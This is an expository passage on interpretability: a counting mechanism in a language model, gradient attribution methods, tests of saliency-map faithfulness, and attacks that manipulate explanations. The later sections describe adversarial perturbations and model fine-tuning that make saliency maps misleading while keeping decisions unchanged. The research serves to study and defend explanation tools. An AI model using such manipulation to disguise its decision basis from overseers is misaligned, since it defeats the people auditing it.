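Here **μ**₄₂ is the average activation for a count of 42, and **μ**_c is the average for another count c. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, changed whether the model broke the line.

The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to fool the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to the symbols "@@", which mark the start of a passage in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code. Strings that the counting heads attended to more tended to be more disruptive.

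Before finding the curve, the researchers tried probes and swapping activations, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They made progress with sparse features, ten of which respond to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35–55 and 45–65. These features lie along the curve, and their overlap made the researchers suspect an underlying continuous shape. They say the geometric analysis takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply to concepts that, unlike a count, have no obvious scale.

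Someone who looks at features one at a time could easily miss such a shape. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that SAE features typically cover curved shapes in local patches, so the shape is visible only when one examines a group of features together. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar position features in openly available models, but their automatic labels often left out their role in counting.

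The exact shape of a representation may matter less than the pictures suggest. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning a language model to break lines. The average error was 4.6 characters after training on the task itself, and 7.3 after training the model to arrange its counts along an ideal helix.

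## Input gradients and saliency maps

Maps and inversions describe what a layer's activations contain. Someone affected by a decision usually asks the narrower question of which parts of the input led to it. One large family of methods uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input to try to answer this.

### A linear model that fits one input

A linear model such as "score = 3 × income − 2 × debt" needs no further explanation, because its coefficients show how much each input counts. A neural network has no such coefficients, but in a small enough region around any one input it behaves almost like a linear model. The *first-order Taylor expansion* expresses this for an input **x**₀:

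f(**x**) ≈ f(**x**₀) + Σ gᵢ · (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)

Each gᵢ is the gradient of the output f with respect to one input, calculated at **x**₀, and it plays the part of a coefficient. For applicant B in the imaginary credit model, with income *a*, savings *b* and debt *c*, this gives

s ≈ −0.5 + 2(a − 0.2) + 2(b − 0.2) − (c − 0.8)

If B's income rises by 0.1, the formula predicts a score of −0.3, which matches the model's output exactly. If it rises by 1, the formula predicts 1.5, but the model gives only 0.7, because income stops raising the score once income and savings together reach 1.

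*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed explaining single predictions with the gradient of the classifier's predicted probability. In one example, a classifier had to tell the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. The gradients showed that one species has smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other has larger ones, whereas a global ranking of the measurements could show only that petal size matters. The classifier had no usable gradient, so the researchers fitted a smooth approximation to its decisions and took the gradients from that, which adds a possible source of error.

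*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* applied the idea to a large image classifier. One backward pass calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel in a photograph. For each pixel, the saliency map shows the largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels. A small change to the brightest pixels would affect the score most.

Such pixels tend to lie on the object. The researchers used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but the researchers' network was trained only on image labels, without any boxes.

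### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures the score's *sensitivity* to an input, not how much the input's value added to the score. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the input and a reference value estimates this *contribution*. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, point out that an input then gets a large contribution only if it differs from the reference and the output is sensitive to it. In their example, a network predicts that a batch of concrete will be weak. The batch's low cement content and young age count towards weakness, while its high blast-furnace slag content counts against it.

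With zero as the reference, the contribution is *gradient × input*. Multiplying applicant B's gradients of 2, 2 and −1 by the inputs gives 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8. Debt now has the largest contribution in absolute size, although the model is less sensitive to it than to income or savings. B's income is low, but its contribution is positive because it is compared with having no income.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also causes problems. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, every pixel of the ball scores 0, so the map can never highlight the ball. Multiplying by the input can also make the map look sharper than the gradients are, because it copies edges from the photograph.

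Thresholds cause another problem. In the credit model, debt starts to affect the score at 0.5. Gradient × input is 0 for a debt of 0.49 and −0.51 for a debt of 0.51, although the score falls by only 0.01. The constant in the formula for h2, which no applicant can change, accounts for the other 0.5.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Applicant A's gradients are 0, 0 and −1, and multiplying them by the inputs doesn't change them because every input is 1. The results of both methods suggest that income and savings did not matter, although A would have been refused without them. Researchers call this *saturation* because these inputs have already had their full effect, so small changes to them make no difference.

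When the gradient is zero because the output is at a peak, Baehrens and colleagues (2009) suggested using the second derivatives (the Hessian). These still show which inputs matter, though not in which direction. On a flat stretch, such as the one A is on, the second derivatives are zero too.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed *integrated gradients*. They choose a baseline input **x′**, move in a straight line from there to the actual input, average the gradients along the way, and multiply by the distance each input has moved:

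attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(**x′** + t(**x** − **x′**))/∂xᵢ dt

For applicant A and a baseline of zero, all three inputs equal t at each point on the path. When t reaches 0.5, income and savings add up to 1 and debt reaches its threshold.

| Part of the path | Income | Savings | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, t from 0 to 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient, t from 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Average gradient | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
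| Distance moved | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The attributions add up to 1.5, the change in the score from −1 at the baseline to 0.5 for A. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. If the attributions do not add up to the change in the output, the sum needs more points. A translation system that Sundararajan and colleagues studied needed 100 to 1,000.

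They justified the method by a list of axioms, or properties that any attribution method should have:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.
- *Sensitivity*: if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Conversely, a feature that the function never uses gets zero.
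- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they calculate it.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- *Symmetry*: two features that play the same role and have the same values get the same score.

Plain gradients fail the sensitivity axiom, as applicant A's case shows. Attribution along a curved or bent path from baseline to input satisfies every axiom except symmetry. For example, if we raise A's income from 0 to 1 before raising the savings, income gets an attribution of 2 and savings get 0. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal features the same attribution.

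An average over several paths can also satisfy the axioms. The *Shapley* method, from economics, switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders. It can disagree with integrated gradients. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baselines are both 0, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, because it determines the output, while Shapley gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that every proof singling out integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

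"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies integrated gradients with axioms, for lack of a trustworthy experiment. If deleting the pixels with the highest attributions lowers the score, those pixels may have mattered, or the network may never have seen an image damaged in that way. The axioms do not guarantee a useful explanation either, and the better practical evidence is that the method has exposed faults in networks. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they needed, it showed that the word "charles" pushed the prediction towards yes/no. In a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule got identical attributions although they had different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

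### What the baseline changes

An attribution explains the difference between two outputs, so it depends on what one compares the input with. Four baselines give four explanations of applicant A's approval:

| Baseline (income, savings, debt) | Baseline score | Income | Savings | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 (applicant B) | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
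| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

All four are complete. With the last baseline, income and savings again get no attribution, because an applicant with 0.5 of each already meets the requirement.

The choice of baseline changes which inputs count against applicant B. With a zero baseline, the attributions for income, savings and debt are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.3, so only debt counts against B. With applicant A as the baseline, they are −0.6, −0.6 and 0.2, so low income and savings explain the refusal. The second set is closer to what B wants to know because it explains why the bank approved A and refused B, whereas the first explains why B scores higher than someone with no income, savings or debt.

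Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. For images they use an all-black picture. But the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so black pixels get no credit, as in the example of the black ball. For text they set every token's vector to zero. No real text produces such an input, but they argue it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

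### Noisy maps, sharp maps and coarse maps

Other variants repair different faults of the plain gradient, and the credit model shows that most of them leave saturation untouched. For applicant A they give these scores:

| Method | Income | Savings | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.2 | about 0 | about 0 | about −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
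| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0 | 0 | −1 |

*SmoothGrad* deals with noise. Saliency maps of deep networks look speckled, with bright pixels scattered all over the image. Samek and colleagues ran consecutive video frames of a weightlifter through an image classifier and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score jumped about much faster than the score itself. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps:

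smoothed map = (1/n) · Σ gradient at (**x** + random noise)

Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. A map made from 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain one. They compared maps by eye, so their evidence concerns how plausible the maps look, and they acknowledge that the speckles might accurately show how the network decides. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that some noisy copies fall outside the range of valid images, which adds new noise to the map. SmoothGrad cannot help applicant A, because noise of this size almost never brings A's income and savings below 1.

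*Guided backpropagation* gives much sharper pictures. It discards every negative signal at a ReLU as it works back through the network, so it keeps only evidence that raises the score. In the credit model, h1 and h2 can only lower the score, so the method discards both signals and returns zeros for every applicant. In image networks, Smilkov and colleagues found that it produced the sharpest maps but often failed on uniform backgrounds. Of the methods they compared, it was also the worst at showing which of two objects supported which class.

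*Grad-CAM* (2016) is better at telling classes apart, because it works with the last convolutional layer, where the units respond to larger and more meaningful parts of the image. Each channel **A**ₖ of that layer is a coarse grid of activations. The method averages the gradient of the class score over the grid to get a weight αₖ for the channel, then adds up the channels:

map = ReLU(Σ αₖ**A**ₖ)

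The result is a blurry patch over the region that supports the class. Multiplying it by a guided-backpropagation map restores fine detail but also brings back that method's faults. In a user study, the explanations helped untrained people recognise the stronger of two networks even when both made the same predictions.

DeepLIFT addresses saturation with a baseline but needs no path. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) replaces each gradient with the change in output from the baseline divided by the change in input. Between the zero baseline and applicant A, the input to h1 falls from 1 to −1, while h1 falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, whereas the gradient at A is 0, so income and savings can receive credit. In this example, a single backward pass gives the same attributions as integrated gradients, though the two methods can differ in networks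 with more layers. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT can also give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

### Relevance propagation, one layer at a time

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backwards, dividing it up at every layer until it reaches the inputs. Suppose unit j adds up the products xᵢwᵢⱼ and a constant to get the total zⱼ, and has received an amount Rⱼ of relevance. The basic rule gives input i a share in proportion to what it added:

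Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2 of that relevance. A tiny number in the denominator prevents division by zero, and a ReLU passes its relevance on unchanged. No relevance is lost, although some of it goes to the constants.

For applicant A, the rule divides a relevance of 0.5, which is the score, into 1 for the score's constant, 0 for h1 and −0.5 for h2. It then splits the −0.5 into −1 for debt and +0.5 for the constant in h2. Income and savings share only the 0 that reached h1.

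Gradient × input gives these same scores. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on DeepLIFT, showed that LRP's basic rule always reduces to gradient × input when the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. The basic rule does not overcome saturation, although Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that do.

The advantage of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is that researchers can change the rule for each kind of layer. One variant gives extra weight to positive contributions, which reduces noise. On an image transformer, this change alone raised an existing LRP method's score on a faithfulness test from 2.53 to 6.06. But somebody has to choose a rule for every new kind of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by defining rules for the basic mathematical operations from which all layers are built.

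### Tokens, attention and normalisation

In a language model, the gradient for a single token is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, but a reader needs one number per token. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe the two usual ways to get that number. Suppose a token's vector is (1, −2) and its gradient is (3, 1). Adding the absolute values of the gradient's entries gives its size, 3 + 1 = 4, which measures sensitivity and is never negative. Gradient × input multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, giving 3 − 2 = 1, which measures contribution and can have either sign.

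Neither works reliably in transformers. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) attributes this mainly to the attention heads and the normalisation layers. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling every entry leaves the result unchanged. The contributions that gradient × input assigns to the entries therefore sum to almost zero, however important the vector is. To fix this, the paper treats the divisor as a constant. It also treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the information a head copies, not through the weights that determine where it copies from.

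Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted to include that choice. An attention head multiplies queries by keys to get a score for each token, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and uses the weights to add up the tokens' value vectors. AttnLRP has a rule for each step:

- *Linear layers* follow the basic LRP rule.
- *Functions of one number*, such as ReLU, pass on their relevance unchanged, and so does normalisation.
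- *Products* give each factor half. A matrix product is a sum of products, so the rule first divides the relevance among the terms in proportion to their size and then halves each share.
- *Softmax* gives its input xᵢ the relevance xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · ΣRⱼ), where sᵢ is the i-th output and the R values are the relevance of the outputs.

The softmax rule loses some relevance by design. Softmax produces equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues treat this default output as a constant and assign part of the relevance to it.

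The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas removing tokens one by one takes a run of the model for each token. Arras and colleagues simplified the calculation further. Treating half of each product as a fixed number halves the gradient without changing the output. With this and similar changes elsewhere, ordinary gradient × input gives the AttnLRP scores. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

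To test the method, Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from the most to the least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the gap between the two curves of the model's output. A good attribution makes the output fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so a larger gap is better. For Llama 2 7B they found:

| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
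| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to attention | −0.82 | 2.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

SmoothGrad's negative score on Wikipedia means that removing the tokens it ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest. Averaging over noisy copies, which makes pictures look better, did not help here.

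Arras and colleagues tested explanations on subject-verb agreement, where grammar suggests which word should matter. They took sentences from real texts in which the model correctly preferred a singular or plural verb, explained the difference between its scores for the two forms, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the highest attributions.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
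|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit traces contributions back through the attention layers and the residual stream but not through the MLPs. No method performed best on every model, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The test also assumes that the model relied on the subject. If the model had used another clue, a faithful attribution would have scored badly.

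### A dispute over the product rule

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in AttnLRP's equal split. For example, suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, AttnLRP assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the intermediate result, which is then split into 6 each for the 2 and the 3. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The function is the same but the attributions differ, so AttnLRP violates implementation invariance. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assign 8 to each number in both cases.

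You et al. then compared attributions with *leave-one-out* scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is removed. For BERT on sentences from film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the older version of LRP, which treats attention weights as constant. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.05, although they satisfy the axiom that AttnLRP breaks. On longer reviews, the two LRP versions were almost level, at 0.25 and 0.26.

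However, leave-one-out is a questionable standard. Like any erasure test that removes one input at a time, it would give applicant A's income and savings scores of zero. It also did worse than the methods that supposedly approximate it when You and colleagues removed many tokens in order of importance. On the longer reviews, the gap between the two removal orders was 3.14 for leave-one-out, 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for the older version. The low correlations therefore show that the methods measure different things, but not which one describes the model better. The dependence on the order of multiplication is a firmer objection because it does not rely on any such standard.

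According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier versions of LRP for transformers also ignore the model's information about each token's position, so they lose any relevance that belongs to the position.

### Long answers and newer methods

Each of these calculations explains one output, usually the score of the next token. A chatbot's answer may have thousands of tokens, and each depends on the ones before it. Suppose the prompt mentions 3 boxes of 4 pens at 2 euros per pen, and the model writes "12 pens" and then "24 euros". The "24" may depend directly on the "12" and the price but very little on the "3" and the "4". An attribution limited to the prompt would then miss the "3" and the "4", even though the "12" depends on them.

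Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, record how much each generated token depends on the prompt and on every earlier generated token, scaling these amounts to add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path back to the prompt. If the generated token "24" depends 60% on the earlier generated token "12" and 40% on the price in the prompt, and "12" depends equally on "3" and "4" in the prompt, then "24" depends 30% on "3", 30% on "4" and 40% on the price. In their tests, this made existing attribution methods more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%. Unlike gradient × input, however, shares of a whole cannot show that a token counted against the answer.

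In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) measure how each input token affects more than the score of one output token. One version measures the effect on the model's whole set of next-token probabilities, and another measures the effect on its confidence. In tests that removed input tokens, these two versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and Bastian (2026) combine the second derivatives that Baehrens and colleagues had suggested with a measure of how much information the prediction loses when a token is hidden. They report more faithful attributions than existing methods across several models.

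Researchers have also adapted older gradient methods to new kinds of model. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adapts Grad-CAM's approach to language models, using gradients to weight the information that attention collects from each token. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, extend integrated gradients to models that start from a masked or noisy text and refine it over many steps. Their attributions show which input tokens matter at each step and layer. They recommend using these attributions as a low-compute first check before experiments that change the model's activations.

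Attributions can also be used to correct a model while it is running. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules during generation to reduce false statements by models that process images and text.

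## Tests of whether saliency maps reflect the model

Saliency methods often give different maps for the same prediction, and for a real network nobody has the correct map to compare them with. A map that highlights a bird's outline doesn't prove that the network recognised the bird by its outline, though most people will assume it does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any network.

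### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a saliency map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. In their first test, they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output layer to the first, and made a new map after each step. In another test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

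The results for random weights were:

| Method | Effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes, even with every layer random |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes, even with every layer random |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change almost at once, but the object's outline remains |

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the values in the maps. When it did, the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell to about zero as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. The correlation stayed higher when they ignored the signs, because multiplying by the input copies the object's outline into the map even when the gradients are random.

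*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights. How sensitive a method appears still depends on the measure used to compare the maps. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps from before and after randomisation were more alike by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

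Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result also depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to it too, and similar maps from the trained and random networks could both be right. They designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's guided-backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's highlighted both. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks.

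The measure of similarity has a flaw of its own. One that Adebayo and colleagues used, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor, which counts as a perfect result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that the gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so the test may reward them for being noisy.

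They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so the lake should stay dark on the map. In an occlusion test, which covers the regions of an image that a map ranks highest, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although they had done badly in the randomisation test. Several members of the team had helped to develop LRP, and occlusion tests have their own problems, but the argument about the lake doesn't depend on either.

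A failed test is evidence about a method on the particular kind of task tested. On ordinary photographs of single objects, a guided-backpropagation map looks much the same whatever the network has learned, so it can't help find the network's faults on such images. A pass is weaker evidence, because random noise would also pass.

### Deleting pixels and training again

In deletion tests such as Achtibat and colleagues' on Llama 2, the output may fall merely because the network was not trained on damaged inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they deleted a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, their classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.5%. Most of the information had survived the deletion, but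 the original network could not use it.

Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore includes new training:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the ranking.

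The researchers used an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, to show why the third step, retraining, matters. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as inputs were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy fell only after 75% of the inputs, all the useless ones, had been removed.

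On three large collections of photographs, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than deleting pixels at random. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random deletion. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the map of each noisy copy before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of the average.

Retraining solves one problem, but it tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose that every applicant's savings equal their income in a bank's records, and the bank's model uses only income. A faithful attribution ranks income first. If we delete income and retrain, the new model will use savings and be just as accurate, so ROAR will rate the attribution as worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of redundant inputs, but argue that when accuracy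 does fall, the deleted inputs were very probably informative to the original network. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) considers the change of network ROAR's more pressing drawback, since a conclusion about the new network may not hold for the original.

The shape of the deleted area can also give away the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a network that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and ROAR deletes it. The new network can then look for the hole, which is always where the object was, and still be right every time. Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information:

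information about the class = information in the remaining pixels + information in the hole's shape − correction

The correction is zero when the deleted area is plainly visible, such as when every deleted pixel has the same colour. ROAD ("remove and debias") fills in deleted areas so that they are hard to recognise. Retraining then makes little difference to the results, so ROAD skips it, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

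Neither test can tell a better explanation from a more compact one. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting pixels that take no account of any network. These are the new networks' accuracies on photographs of birds:

| Share of the image deleted | Scattered random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
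| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing one pixel loses little information if its neighbours remain, but removing a rectangle can erase a whole object, such as a bird. Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps, which makes the marked areas more compact. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own maps improved their ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues had observed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so compactness may account for much of the difference they found.

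*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests because it deals with the unfamiliar inputs, but notes that retraining takes so much computation that ROAR has been limited to small experiments. Retraining a large language model for every ranking is infeasible, so tests like Achtibat and colleagues' skip this step and remain open to Hooker and colleagues' objection. Madsen and colleagues suggest designing models so that faithfulness is easy to measure. For example, if a model were trained throughout on inputs with missing parts, deletions would not produce unfamiliar inputs, and researchers could test the same model they wanted to explain.

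### Changing the map but not the decision

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for tiny changes to an image that alter its saliency map as much as possible. If **δ** is the change to the image **x**, they maximised

difference between map(**x**) and map(**x** + **δ**)

on two conditions: no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε, and the predicted class must stay the same. One version of the attack reduces the scores of the pixels that ranked highest, another moves the map's centre as far as possible, and a third pushes the map into a region the attacker chooses. On ImageNet photographs, all three could produce very different maps from images that looked the same to a person. The attacks worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

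The reason is that a function's slope can change quickly while its value barely moves. If **g** is the gradient at **x** and **H** is the table of second derivatives, then for a small change

f(**x** + **δ**) ≈ f(**x**) + **g** · **δ**

gradient at **x** + **δ** ≈ **g** + **Hδ**

An attacker needs a direction in which **g** · **δ** is small and **Hδ** is large, and an image with many thousands of pixels has many such directions. The imaginary credit model shows the extreme case. For an applicant with an income of 0.5, savings of 0.51 and a debt of 1, the score is 0.5 and the gradients are 0, 0 and −1. If savings drop to 0.49, the score is 0.48 and the bank still approves the loan, but the gradients are now 2, 2 and −1, because the applicant has crossed the threshold below which income and savings affect the score.

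The gradients are correct at both the original and the slightly changed input, so a fragile map isn't necessarily unfaithful. Fragility counts as a failure only if we assume, as many tests do, that a model processes similar inputs in the same way. It is a practical problem either way. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, made saliency maps resemble pictures of their choice and traced the weakness to the curvature of the network's output. Their defence was to calculate the map with a smoother function in place of ReLU:

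softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

With a large β, this function is almost the same as ReLU, and with a smaller β, the corner becomes a gentle bend. With β = 10, the gradient for income in the example above would change from about 0.95 to 1.05, instead of from 0 to 2. This makes the map harder to manipulate, but the map then describes a smoothed version of the model. Averaging gradients over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, has a similar effect and the same drawback. A developer can also train the network to resist small changes to its inputs. According to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), such networks give more interpretable maps without averaging. However, the paper judges a map by how well it matches the image, which is a measure of plausibility.

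Smoothing does little to stop someone who controls the weights from making saliency maps misleading. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned image classifiers so that their maps became misleading on images in general, with little loss of accuracy. The bank whose applicants all have savings equal to their income could do something similar by replacing h1 = ReLU(1 − a − b) with ReLU(1 − 2a). Every decision about these applicants would stay the same, but for a refused applicant like B, the gradients for income and savings would change from 2 and 2 to 4 and 0, so the explanation would omit savings.

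This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training may produce either version. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If one trained model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on savings, a faithful ranking must differ between the two models. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked.

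### A question that some attributions cannot answer

A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. Integrated gradients seem to offer an answer, since a positive attribution for income suggests that more of it is better. But consider two models that use only income *a*:

- Model P gives the score *a*.
- Model Q gives 3*a* up to an income of 0.5, and 2 − *a* above that.

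Models P and Q both give a score of 0 at an income of 0 and a score of 1 at an income of 1. With zero as the baseline, an applicant with an income of 1 therefore gets an attribution of 1 in both models. Earning slightly more would raise that applicant's score in model P and lower it in model Q.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone. The theorem therefore covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that applies Shapley values to machine learning.

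Suppose a user sees only the attributions for an input **x** and has to decide which of two ways the output behaves as feature *j* varies within a distance δ of its present value. "Rising" and "falling" would be one such pair, and "changing" and "not changing" another. Let *specificity* be the probability that the user is right when the first behaviour is the true one, and *sensitivity* the probability of being right when the second is, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

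specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a better result than guessing. The proof constructs a model that combines any given behaviour near **x** with any given attribution. This is possible because a complete attribution also depends on what the model does far from **x**, between the input and the baseline.

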